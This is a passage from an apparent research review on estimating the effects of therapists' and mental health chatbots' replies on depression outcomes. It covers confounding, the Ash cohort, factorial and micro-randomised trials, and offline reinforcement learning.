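In *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2020) studied cognitive behavioural therapy that patients in England received by instant messaging between 2012 and 2018. The patients completed the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at their first assessment and before every session. The researchers started with 17,572 patients and 90,934 session transcripts, and kept 14,899 patients for the final analysis.

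Reading that many transcripts by hand would take years, so researchers trained a neural network to categorize them. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*, a psychologist first sorted the therapists' words in nearly 300 sessions into 24 categories, and the network learned to apply the same categories to the rest. "Change methods" are the techniques of the therapy, such as teaching coping skills or looking for other explanations of an upsetting event.

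The unit of analysis was the patient. The researchers related the amount of each category that a patient received to two yes-or-no results: reliable improvement, meaning a fall too large to put down to measurement error, and engagement, meaning attendance at two or more sessions. These are the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Larger amounts of | Reliable improvement | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
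| Change methods | 1.11 (1.06–1.17) | 1.20 (1.12–1.27) |
| Talk unrelated to therapy | 0.89 (0.85–0.92) | 0.88 (0.84–0.92) |

Medical Device Network reports an overall reliable improvement rate of 63.4%. For a patient with that chance of improving, an odds ratio of 1.11 raises it to 65.8%, and one of 0.89 lowers it to 60.7%. These changes are per unit of the measures in the regression, not per message.

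A gap of 2.4 percentage points could easily have another cause. Suppose 70% of motivated patients improve and 58% of the others do. If 60% of the patients who receive more change methods are motivated, compared with 40% of those who receive less, motivation alone produces the whole gap. Such an imbalance is plausible because therapists can spend more of the session on techniques when patients have done their homework, while patients who haven't may make small talk. Reviewing homework was also associated with improvement in this study, and therapists can only review homework that patients have done. Ewbank and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Sly Saint (2019) quotes on a patients' forum, that patient factors they did not include probably affect outcomes. They also worked for Ieso Digital Health, the company that provided the therapy.

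### Twenty million messages

A much larger archive comes from Talkspace, a commercial service where licensed therapists and clients leave each other text messages. Imel, Tanana and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, analysed 20,600,274 messages from 166,644 clients and 4,973 therapists, or about 124 messages per client. A language model sorted the messages by intervention type and topic. The study measured symptoms with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about death and self-harm.

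All the interventions and topics together had a multiple correlation of 0.13 with the change in PHQ-8 scores, so they account for about 1.7% of the variation (0.13 squared). If a developer subtracted a prediction with this accuracy from users' results, the trial of 282 users in the previous section would still need 277 users.

The correlations with how many weeks clients stayed (0.43) and how satisfied they were (0.46) were much higher, so the same categories account for roughly 18% and 21% of the variation in those outcomes. The correlation with weeks may be partly an artifact, because therapists write different things in the twentieth week than in the first, and only clients who stay receive the later messages. A developer who trained a model on these data would find it much easier to predict whether clients keep writing than whether their depression improves.

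More supportive counselling was associated with better outcomes. Counting categories leaves out how well a therapist said something and when, so the low correlation for symptoms doesn't prove that therapists' words hardly matter. At least five of the nine authors worked for Lyssn.io, which makes software for evaluating therapy, and another worked for Talkspace.

### The same technique between therapists and within a caseload

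A correlation between what therapists say and how much their clients' symptoms change can combine two comparisons, one between therapists and one between clients of the same therapist. Suppose reflections, in which a therapist restates what the client has said, make up 20% of one therapist's statements and 10% of another's. Comparing these therapists' clients shows whether people do better with a therapist who reflects a lot. If the first therapist uses reflections in 25% of statements with one client and 15% with another, comparing those two clients shows whether a client does better when the same therapist reflects more.

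Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, separated the two comparisons. They used recordings of 2,974 sessions between 610 clients and 48 therapists at an American university's counselling centre. Software transcribed the recordings, with a word error rate of about 30%, and labelled 845,953 therapist statements. Its labels agreed well with those of human raters for open questions and less well for reflections. The software also gave each session an empathy score from 1 to 5.

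The researchers averaged each skill over a client's sessions and related it to the client's last score on a distress scale from 0 to 4, adjusting for the first score. Mean distress fell from 1.88 to 1.26. Negative coefficients here mean that more of the skill went with less distress at the end, in standard deviations:

| Skill | Between therapists | Within a therapist's caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | −0.08 (−0.16 to −0.004) | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
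| Reflections | −0.09 (−0.17 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Empathy | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.03) |

Clients of therapists who asked more open questions did slightly better, but among clients of the same therapist, those who were asked more open questions did no better than the others. Reflections showed the same pattern, although the uncertainty interval for clients of the same therapist is wide enough to include a link as large as the one between therapists.

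The within-caseload comparison is closer to what reinforcement learning needs, because it holds the therapist constant and varies the replies. The comparison between therapists is closer to comparing two policies. Therapists who reflect a lot may also be more experienced or better at remembering what clients have told them, and either difference could explain their results instead. Open questions and reflections were correlated at 0.50, so it is also hard to attribute the results to one rather than the other.

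Therapists have strong habits, so their clients receive very different amounts of a technique, and a few hundred clients can be enough to detect a pattern. A chatbot that randomly decides before each reply whether to use a technique gives all its users similar amounts of it, which is why the previous section needed 85,000 users. But therapists who use a technique more often may also differ in other ways that affect their clients' symptoms, which makes the technique's effect hard to isolate.

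### Confounding by indication

A therapist may save a demanding technique for the clients in their caseload who are stuck, and these clients tend to have worse results whatever the therapist does. Epidemiologists call the resulting false association between the technique and poor results confounding by indication, because the patient's condition is the indication for the treatment. It makes some very effective drugs look dangerous, since the people who take them are seriously ill.

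Suppose a therapist has 200 clients, half of them stuck and half already recovering. Activity planning would improve any client's score by 1 point. The therapist uses it with 80 of the stuck clients and 20 of the recovering ones.

| Clients | With planning | Average fall | Without planning | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 80 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Recovering | 20 | 6 | 80 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 2.8 | 100 | 4.2 |

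In the bottom row, planning seems to make people 1.4 points worse, just as condolences seemed to do harm in the earlier example.

Comparing clients only within the stuck group and within the recovering group gives the right answer, a benefit of 1 point. But this requires an accurate record of who was stuck. If the therapist knows who is stuck but the notes put one client in five into the wrong group, then of every 100 clients recorded as stuck, 80 are stuck and 20 are recovering. Planning still looks harmful by about 0.8 points in each recorded group, so using the notes removes only about a quarter of the bias.

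Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this problem. Among clients of the same therapist, they found that therapists scored lower on empathy with those who started with more distress, so an unadjusted comparison could have credited empathy with the results of easier cases. They found no such relation for open questions or reflections, and concluded that hidden confounding was unlikely to explain the links with improvement. That conclusion goes too far, because therapists react to more than the intake score. A client who starts with mild distress and has a terrible fourth week may get many more reflections from then on.

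### Therapists who adapt

Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, argue that therapy is normally responsive, meaning that the emerging context affects behaviour. They contrast this with "ballistic" action, which continues regardless of what happens after it starts. Therapists respond to context when they choose a treatment or a topic, and even halfway through a sentence.

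One of their examples is a session with Rhoda, a student with anorexia whose mother had gone away and left her to do the housekeeping. The therapist suggested that the mother was overreacting to Rhoda's claims of independence, much as Rhoda had overreacted by not eating when her family said she ate too much. Rhoda fell silent, then steered the conversation away from eating. The therapist softened the interpretation and agreed, in effect, that Rhoda had too much to do. A researcher counting interpretations would probably find more in sessions with patients who accept them. The count would partly measure how receptive the patients were, and receptive patients may do better anyway.

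Adapting a technique to each client can also hide its benefit. Suppose one client needs 10 open questions to explore a problem fully and another needs 30. A good therapist asks each the right number, and both improve by 5 points. The correlation between number of questions and improvement is zero, although either client would have done worse with fewer. If the therapist notices that the second client needs more questions but stops at 20, that client improves less than the first despite being asked more, and the correlation becomes negative.

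Elliott et al. (2023) combined 43 samples in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* and found virtually no relation between reflections and effectiveness, whether they measured it within the session, just after it or at the end of treatment. Cunha and colleagues, in a study described in the systematic review *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, found that challenges, interpretations and self-disclosure were more common in cases with poor results, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.19. Those techniques may have done harm, but therapists may also have turned to them when gentler methods weren't working.

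Critics of this argument thought the problem was merely technical. Silberschatz recommended more complex measures, and Sechrest recommended more complex analyses. *Drugs, Recipes, Babies, Bathwater, and Psychotherapy Process Outcome Relations* (1994) replied that trying Sechrest's multivariate suggestions produced no better result, and that the real fault was in how researchers interpreted the correlations.

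However, responsiveness can be used to explain away any disappointing correlation, including one for a useless technique. A null result in an archive where therapists adapt is not evidence that a technique fails or that it works.

Direct measurements show therapists adapting to their patients, at least a little. *A computational approach to measure the linguistic characteristics of psychotherapy* (Miner, Fleming and colleagues, 2022) analysed 73 sessions for links between changes in a patient's language and later changes in the therapist's. Of 18,688 possible links, 303 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The most common involved the pace of speech: twelve therapists slowed down when their patient sped up, or the reverse. Therapists' language was related to the patient's diagnosis but not to the severity of symptoms. However, most of the patients had minimal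 or mild depression, so therapists had little severity to react to. In *Therapist-patient correspondence in internet-based CBT for chronic pain*, patients who asked more about the treatment material got more teaching from their therapists (a correlation of 0.45), and patients who wrote more messages that weren't questions got more empathic statements (0.41).

More adaptable therapists may also get better results. *Treatment Adherence: The Importance of Therapist Flexibility in Relation to Therapy Outcomes* reports that therapists who varied their use of technique more from client to client tended to have better outcomes across their caseloads. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, found something similar in 80,885 text conversations between 408 volunteer crisis counsellors and people in distress. Afterwards, people were asked by message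 whether they felt better, the same or worse, and 19.2% of the conversations had an answer. The researchers compared the 40 most successful counsellors with the 40 least successful. Both groups used similar language at the start of conversations, but as conversations went on, the successful counsellors' language differed more between conversations that ended well and ones that ended badly.

The crisis line is a better setting for comparing counsellors than most clinics, because people wait in a queue and counsellors usually take the next person. More and less successful counsellors both took the first conversation in the queue about 60% of the time, and they dealt with a similar mix of problems. Althoff and colleagues also grouped opening messages with similar wording, so they could compare counsellors' replies to nearly identical messages. The more successful counsellors wrote longer replies,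 checked their understanding more often and used fewer stock phrases.

Some counsellors must have been put in the wrong group by chance, since a counsellor needed only 16 rated conversations to qualify. A counsellor who helps 62% of people could easily score 50% or 74% over 16 conversations. People who feel better at the end of a chat also may not have fewer symptoms a fortnight later.

### What a client says next

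Researchers can get an outcome for every therapist turn by looking at what the client says next. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, with 119,233 client utterances from 1,573 sessions. They used language models to rate how much empathy and exploration (asking the client to say more) each therapist turn contained, how much the client disclosed in the next turn, and which emotions the client expressed. The models' ratings agreed reasonably well with those of trained students, who were not clinicians.

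A one-standard-deviation increase in the therapist's empathy was associated with an increase of 0.086 standard deviations in the client's disclosure, and the coefficient for exploration was also 0.086. Empathy was associated with more sadness, fear, anxiety and depression in the next turn (0.118) and with slightly less enjoyment (−0.037). The rapport rating from the previous session had no clear relation to disclosure.

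No other study in this section offers as many turn-level associations, but they are small and the direction of cause is unclear. The model adjusted for rapport and the number of sessions so far, but not for what the client had said just before the therapist spoke. For example, a client halfway through describing a divorce gets an empathic reply and then continues the story. The client's next turn is full of disclosure and sadness because the client's previous turn was. To separate the effect of the reply from that of the story, the researchers would need to compare therapist turns that follow very similar client statements, as Althoff and colleagues did with opening messages.

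The archive also covers only 37 clients and has no symptom scores. The results can't show whether a client who cries after an empathic reply is getting worse or is finally talking about the problem, so a developer would not know whether to reward or penalise the reply.

### The Ash cohort

Among these studies, the largest set of published results for a chatbot with fortnightly PHQ-9 scores comes from the chatbot Ash. For *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited users through advertisements on Meta's platforms between May and September 2025. The analysis included adults in the United States who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 at the start and completed at least one later questionnaire. The researchers excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts.

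Of 1,808 user records, 305 met all the conditions. Many of the other 1,503 people may have had mild symptoms or needed more care than an app can give. But the requirement to complete a later questionnaire also excluded everyone who tried Ash, disliked it and left within two weeks, and those people could have had worse results.

| | Start | Week 6 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 15.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
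| GAD-7 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 |

By week 10, 3.8% of users had deteriorated on the PHQ-9 and 1.2% on the GAD-7.

Hull and colleagues had no control group, so they compared these falls with figures from other research. They cite an average improvement of 16% in the control groups of psychotherapy trials, which would be about 2.5 points from a starting score of 15.5. That would leave 2.8 of the 5.3 points to attribute to Ash. If the right comparison were the Therabot waiting list, which improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks, only about 1 point would be left. Ash users needed high scores to enter, so regression to the mean must account for some of the fall, but nobody can tell from this cohort how much.

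The researchers then tried to connect the falls with the amount of use. They split the first six weeks into three fortnights, and for each user and fortnight they calculated the change in the PHQ-9 score, the number of days on which the person used Ash, the minutes of use and the number of words exchanged. The unit of analysis was one user's fortnight, so there were at most 915 of them. Their model was

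$$\Delta PHQ_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_{ij} + \beta_2 C_i + \beta_3 (E_{ij}\times C_i) + \beta_4 W_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is how much user $i$ used Ash in fortnight $j$, $C_i$ is the user's group, $W_j$ adjusts for the fortnight, $u_i$ allows each user a different average change, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what remains unexplained. A separate statistical analysis grouped users by how their scores changed over ten weeks. The groups were 147 non-responders, 129 improving users and 29 rapidly improving users.

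The main coefficient, $\beta_3$, measures how much more strongly use was associated with falling scores in the improving groups than among non-responders. Each extra day of use in a fortnight was associated with an additional fall of 0.37 points in the improving group and 0.49 in the rapidly improving group. Minutes of use showed the same pattern in both groups, but words exchanged showed it clearly only in the improving group. Hull and colleagues concluded that consistent engagement predicted greater symptom reduction.

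The analysis used PHQ-9 scores both to group people and to measure the outcome. People were put in the non-responder group because their scores hardly moved, so there was little change for the amount of use to predict. Scores in the other groups changed a lot, so anything that tended to accompany that change would show a steeper slope.

Timing alone could produce such a result. Average use dropped from 248 minutes in the first fortnight to 143 in the second and 94 in the third. Suppose everyone's use of Ash followed this decline but had no effect on their scores, and that scores fell by 6, 4 and 2 points in those fortnights among rapid improvers and stayed the same among non-responders. In the rapidly improving group, the busiest fortnight would also have the biggest fall, and the model would estimate that each doubling of minutes lowered scores by nearly 3 points. The term $W_j$ does not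 prevent this, because it subtracts the same amount from every group in a given fortnight, while scores follow a different course in each group. In the real data, use also varied between people in the same fortnight, so any such bias was probably much weaker than in this example.

Even a correct association between use and improvement would not show which came first. More conversations may make a user feel better, but a user who already feels a bit better may also have more energy to open the app and talk. Use can also rise during a bad fortnight, as may have happened in the Rosie trial, where heavier users were more anxious. Of the users who stopped before week 6, 22.3% had already improved, so lower use did not always mean a worse outcome.

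Hull and colleagues first modelled all users together, then split them by group after seeing those exploratory results. They also filled in missing scores with estimates. Both choices are common, but they make the coefficients more a reason to run a trial than a measure of Ash's effect. Minutes and words also don't capture what individual replies said, so this model would count a thousand words of good advice the same as a thousand words of flattery.

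### What adjustment would need

Researchers can estimate from data like these what they would have found if a coin flip had decided who got each treatment. One method weights each person by the inverse of their chance of getting the treatment they got. In the table of 200 clients, a stuck client had an 80% chance of activity planning. Each of the 80 who received it counts 1.25 times, and each of the 20 who did not counts 5 times, so both groups represent all 100 stuck clients. When the recovering clients are weighted in the same way, the average fall is 4 points with planning and 3 without, which matches the true benefit of 1 point.

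This works only if the data contain everything that influenced both the therapist's choice and the client's result. Text therapy has an advantage over recorded speech because the transcript contains most of what the therapist knew. The Ieso archive also has a PHQ-9 score before every session, which makes it the most promising of the therapist archives. It still lacks the therapist's private impressions and the referral letter. Researchers would also have to estimate how likely each therapist was to choose each technique.

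Observational studies also need therapists to vary what they do with similar patients, just as they need a chatbot to vary its replies. If every therapist gives a crisis number to every suicidal patient, as they should, researchers can't use weighting to estimate the effect of giving the number.

Treatment that lasts several weeks is harder to analyze, because a mid-treatment score is affected by the therapist's earlier replies and also influences the later ones. Suppose empathic replies in weeks 1 and 2 lower the week-2 score by 2 points, and the benefit lasts. The therapist then uses activity planning mainly with clients whose week-2 scores are still high. An analysis that ignores the week-2 score will make planning look less effective than it is, because the clients who received it were already doing worse. An analysis that simply holds the week-2 score constant will compare clients with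 the same score, and so leave out the 2-point effect of the early empathy. Researchers have to analyze each stage separately and adjust for only what the therapist knew when making each choice. This requires a series of sessions and scores with no gaps. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, only 205 of the 610 clients had six or more recorded sessions.

A chatbot developer could have much better data than any of these archives. The chatbot chooses each reply based only on the text and instructions it receives, and the developer can store these along with the reply's probability. The record also has to show what the user saw. Ash, for example, has a safety layer that can block a reply and substitute another, and it sends a summary and suggestions for next time after each conversation. If the developer stored only the first draft of each reply, training would assign credit or blame to words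 the user never saw. The stored probabilities help attribute symptom changes to what the chatbot said, but not to the amount of use, because the user decides when to talk and for how long.

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on stored conversations, needs all of this and a safeguard against mistaking chance differences for real effects. Suppose the archive contains 1,000 uncommon replies, each received by 500 users, and none has any effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average result for each reply has a standard error of about 0.27. By chance, the best-scoring reply will look almost 0.9 points better than average, which is over a hundred times the value of one follow-up in the earlier example. A method that simply chooses the best-scoring reply will send it to everyone. Developers therefore make offline methods pessimistic, by marking down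 replies with little evidence behind them or by keeping the new policy close to the old one. With so few scores per conversation, a properly pessimistic method would often change very little.

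## Trials that randomise techniques or individual messages

When researchers randomly assign techniques to participants, the choice can't depend on how ill people are or how well they are doing. This removes the confounding by indication that makes therapy transcripts hard to interpret. Factorial trials randomise several techniques at once. In the simplest version, a quarter of the participants get technique A, a quarter get technique B, a quarter get both and a quarter get neither. Every participant's data help to estimate the effect of each technique, because half of the participants get A and half don't, and the same is true of B.

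### Five skills taught by an app

*Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025) reports on RESiLIENT, a Japanese trial with 3,936 adults whose depression was too mild for a diagnosis (mean PHQ-9 score of 8.1 at the start). The researchers randomly assigned them to 12 groups of about 328. Nine groups used an app that taught one or two skills: behavioural activation (doing more pleasant activities), cognitive restructuring (correcting negative thoughts), problem solving, assertion training, and behaviour therapy for insomnia. Of the other three groups, one waited six weeks, one read health information, and one only completed the PHQ-9 weekly and received encouraging emails. At week 6, 97% answered the questionnaire.

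The trial contained four overlapping factorial trials, each pairing behavioural activation with another skill and using the waiting group as the control. The table gives each skill's benefit in PHQ-9 points at week 6. The last column gives the difference between learning both skills and learning behavioural activation alone.

| Skill | Average effect (95% interval) | Alone, compared with waiting | Added to behavioural activation |
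|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.62) | 2.22 | – |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 1.84 | −0.05 |
| Problem solving | 0.91 (0.57 to 1.25) | 1.77 | 0.05 |
| Assertion training | 0.87 (0.51 to 1.22) | 1.85 | −0.14 |
| Insomnia therapy | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 2.13 | −0.27 |

The average effects are misleading. Cognitive restructuring appears to have an effect of 0.90 points, but that is the average of 1.84 points for people who would otherwise have waited and no effect for people who were already learning behavioural activation. The paper attributes this difference to encouraging emails, self-monitoring and the expectation of improvement, which benefited every group using the app and which a second skill could not provide again.

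A further analysis separated the effects of the skills from these shared influences. Each skill lowered scores by 0.55 to 1.00 points at week 6 and by 0.78 to 1.19 points at week 26. At week 26, people who had learned two skills were doing slightly better than people who had learned one, a benefit that was not apparent at week 6.

The group that only completed weekly questionnaires and received emails also finished 1.21 points better than the waiting group (0.72 to 1.70). This is stronger evidence than Chung and Park's that answering a questionnaire repeatedly can lower the score. The health information group was harder to outperform on anxiety, insomnia and wellbeing, which suggests that much of the benefit of weekly PHQ-9s may have been limited to the PHQ-9. A chatbot trial therefore needs a control group that answers the questionnaire as often as the chatbot's users do.

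### Seven components of internet therapy

IMPROVE-2, a British trial, tested people with more severe symptoms. In *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*, Watkins, Newbold and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 767 adults who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 to one of 32 combinations of seven components, so that half of the participants received each component. Average scores fell by 7.79 points during treatment, but no component had a clear effect at that point. Six months later, when 506 people answered, only absorption training had a clear effect. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* explains that this component teaches people to immerse themselves in what they are doing, for instance by comparing memories of being absorbed and not absorbed in a task.

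The published benefit of absorption training is 0.54 points (90% interval 0.11 to 0.97), but the real difference is probably twice as large, at 1.08 points (0.22 to 1.94). Watkins and colleagues coded each component as +1 when present and −1 when absent, so a coefficient measures half the difference in outcome between having the component and not having it. The widths of the intervals support this reading, because a difference between two halves of a sample should be twice as uncertain as the average of the whole sample, yet the intervals for the components are about as wide as the one for the average fall in scores. However, with seven components, two follow-ups and 90% intervals, chance alone would produce one or two intervals that exclude zero.

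The doubled figures also make the null results less conclusive. Functional analysis, which looks for the triggers and consequences of unhelpful habits, had the largest benefit of the other components just after treatment. Its doubled interval runs from 0.78 points worse to 1.12 points better, so its effect could be as large as those in RESiLIENT. The two trials may also agree because participants in IMPROVE-2 had three or four components on average, and in RESiLIENT even a second skill added nothing in the short run. Watkins and colleagues attribute the overall improvement mainly to spontaneous remission, features that all the components share, and expectations.

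### From a skill to a single message

If a chatbot takes 50 replies to teach a skill that lowers the PHQ-9 score by 1 point, and every reply contributes equally, each reply lowers the score by 0.02 points. RESiLIENT compared about 656 people who had a given skill with 656 who did not, and its intervals extend about 0.35 points on either side of the estimate. With the same spread of scores, a trial would need roughly 900,000 people to detect the effect of a single reply.

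Dividing the point equally among the replies is also doubtful, because half of the instructions for a sleep schedule may be useless without the other half. If the user has already learned behavioural activation, all 50 replies together may have little effect for several months.

Skills are a more practical unit. *Personalised & optimised therapy (POT) algorithm using five cognitive and behavioural skills* (Wason, 2025) describes a system built on RESiLIENT data from 4,469 adults. It predicts each person's change in PHQ-9 score at week 26 and uses the predictions to choose which skills to teach them. Lutz, Cuijpers and colleagues describe a successor trial, BEATRICE, which adds up depression scores over 12 months instead of using only the last one, so an improvement counts for more the earlier it starts.

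### Micro-randomised trials

A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person repeatedly. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of BariFit, a trial with people who had had weight-loss surgery. Every morning for 112 days, the system chose at random, with equal probability, whether to text each participant about keeping a food log. The proximal outcome, meaning a response soon after the action, was whether the person completed the log that day. Each participant provided up to 112 of these outcomes.

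The usual analysis estimates a causal excursion effect, which compares sending a message now with not sending one, while earlier messages follow the trial's randomisation rule. The effect can differ by context, such as whether the person filled in the log the day before. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) extends the method to several kinds of message, each compared with sending nothing. If a kind of message has a positive effect in some context, the system should send it more often there than it did in the trial.

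A trial can be small if it measures outcomes often. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) tested ways of reviewing practice conversations. Their 25 psychotherapy students talked to simulated patients over five weeks, and after each of 171 conversations the system randomly chose one of four reviews. Students rated the review that combined AI feedback with reflection on particular replies 1.29 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than a general reflection without feedback (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29). But after the combined review they asked fewer strong questions in the next conversation, according to an automatic measure, so the choice of outcome would have affected which review appeared better.

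Micro-randomised trials in mental health also rely on early outcomes. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed therapy-based text messages meant to improve mood. Mood can change within hours, whereas a PHQ-9 score is affected by everything the user has received over several weeks.

### One changed decision and the final score

Qian's distal causal excursion effect connects repeated randomisation to an outcome at the end of the study. It asks what would happen if the trial's rule were followed everywhere except at one decision point. At that point, one version always sends the message and the other never does. If $D$ is the trial's rule and $Y$ is the final outcome, the effect at decision $t$ is

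$$\tau(t)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y(D_{t\to 1})-Y(D_{t\to 0})\right]$$

The arrows show what the rule does at that one point. The chatbot's later choices remain random, so the effect is an average over all the ways the conversation might continue.

The calculation relies on three assumptions. First, one user's messages must not affect another user's outcome, and the recorded outcome must be the one that follows from the messages the user received. Second, both options must have a real chance of being chosen each time the system randomises. Third, given everything recorded so far, the choice must be unrelated to how the user would have fared under either option. A micro-randomised trial guarantees the second and third by design, but the first could fail if users discuss their messages in an online forum.

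Under these assumptions, the developer can calculate the effect by weighting outcomes:

$$\tau(t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p^1_t(A_t\mid H_t)}{p_t(A_t\mid H_t)}\,Y-\frac{p^0_t(A_t\mid H_t)}{p_t(A_t\mid H_t)}\,Y\right]$$

Here $A_t$ is what the system did and $H_t$ is the record up to that point. The denominator is the probability of that action under the trial's rule. The numerator $p^1_t$ is 1 if the action matches "always send" and 0 otherwise, and $p^0_t$ is the equivalent for "never send". The developer divides each user's outcome by the probability of what that user received, adds the results for users who got the message, subtracts the results for users who didn't, and divides by the total number of users.

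For example, suppose a chatbot makes two random choices. It first suggests taking walks, with a probability of 60%, and a week later it asks about the user's sleep, with a probability of 50%. Users whose scores would otherwise fall by 2 points gain another 0.1 points directly from the suggestion, 1 point if they take walks, and 0.3 points from the question about sleep. The suggestion raises the share of users who take walks from 30% to 50%. These are the average falls:

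| | No question about sleep | Question about sleep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.45 |
| Suggestion | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.75 |

The distal effect of the suggestion is 0.3 points. Of this, 0.1 is direct and 0.2 is indirect, because 20% more users gain 1 point from walking. With 100 users, the weighting formula gives the same answer:

$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{60\times 2.75}{0.6}-\frac{40\times 2.45}{0.4}\right)=\frac{275-245}{100}=0.3$$

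A developer who compared only users who took walks would find only the direct effect of 0.1. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) develops a method for separating direct from indirect effects in such trials. Separating them requires stronger assumptions, because the chatbot randomises the suggestion but not the walking.

An action's effect also includes how it changes later opportunities. If the suggestion annoyed 20% of users into muting the chatbot, those users would miss the question about sleep, which they would otherwise have received half the time. The suggestion's value would therefore fall by $0.2\times0.5\times0.3=0.03$ points. A proximal analysis would not capture this loss.

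Because hundreds of decisions would give hundreds of separate effects, Qian estimates their average, or a line or curve showing how they change over time. The method also subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, and an inaccurate baseline does not bias the estimate. In simulations with as few as 30 people, the 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But such intervals can be very wide, and in the running example, estimating the average effect of one follow-up still takes about 85,000 users.

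### HeartSteps

Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, a six-week trial with 37 sedentary adults. Five times a day, 210 times in all, the app could send a suggestion to walk or stretch. Participants were eligible at about 80% of these times, since the app sent nothing when they were driving, already walking or offline. At eligible times, it sent one with a probability of 60%. The analysis covered suggestions from the first five weeks, and the final outcome was the average daily step count in week 6.

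On average, one suggestion raised the week-6 count by an estimated 69 steps a day, with a 95% interval from 107 fewer to 245 more. Even the central estimate is hard to believe, because if the effects simply added up, the roughly 84 suggestions each person received in those five weeks would have added about 7,200 steps a day. The estimate is probably mostly due to chance.

Earlier suggestions appeared to work better. In a linear model, the estimated effect is 344 extra steps a day at the first decision (from 74 fewer to 761 more) and falls by 3.4 steps with each later decision (from a drop of 7.5 to a rise of 0.7). Both intervals include zero, so the decline is uncertain. A more flexible curve peaks at the end of the first week and reaches zero around the end of the second. Qian reasonably suggests that early prompts may help people start a habit, while later ones may come after the habit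 has formed or after people have stopped paying attention.

If the pattern were real and applied to depression, early replies would deserve more credit than late ones, even though they are further from the final questionnaire. A training method that automatically gives less credit to actions further from the outcome would wrongly favour the late replies.

Researchers can also use the same kind of data to search for a better policy. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, note that reinforcement learning in this field usually maximises short-term rewards, while clinicians often care about results months later. Their method estimates the final outcome under a new policy by reweighting old data. To keep the weights from growing too large, it keeps early decisions close to the trial's rule and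 lets later ones move towards the new policy.

In the earlier example, where follow-ups rose from 50% to 60%, a million old conversations gave only as much information as about eight new ones. If the increase instead grew steadily from zero at the first reply to 10 percentage points at the last, the million would give as much information as about 19,000 new ones. But the developer would learn little about changing the early replies, and early messages mattered most in HeartSteps, if the pattern found there is real.

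### Trials with chatbots and reinforcement learning

The best recent test of a conversational strategy kept the chatbot's style fixed for each user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, humorous and personal, and claiming feelings of its own. They randomly assigned each user to one of five levels of this trait. They also randomised whether people discussed personal topics or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

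Users felt 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale immediately after talking to relationship-seeking versions, but this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, the style had made no difference to emotional health, a combined measure that included a four-item depression and anxiety questionnaire. The 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a PHQ-9 point either way if scores have a standard deviation of 5. This is a precise null result for a general-population sample, and the trial could measure it because each user had one style throughout. People who discussed personal topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics.

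*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes another four-week trial, which randomised text or voice and the type of conversation with ChatGPT. It measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use rather than symptoms of depression. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot. That adjustment weakens the result because voice may itself have changed how long people talked, and voice and text users who spent the same amount of time are no longer randomised groups.

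At least one large trial has tested whether choosing messages by reinforcement learning improves symptom scores. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, randomly assigned 1,121 adults to 60 days of messages chosen by an algorithm, messages chosen at random, or messages that only asked about mood. Across all three groups, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24%, but the groups did not differ significantly, so none of the improvement could be attributed to the algorithm. As in RESiLIENT, monitoring alone and regression to the mean may have contributed to the lower scores.

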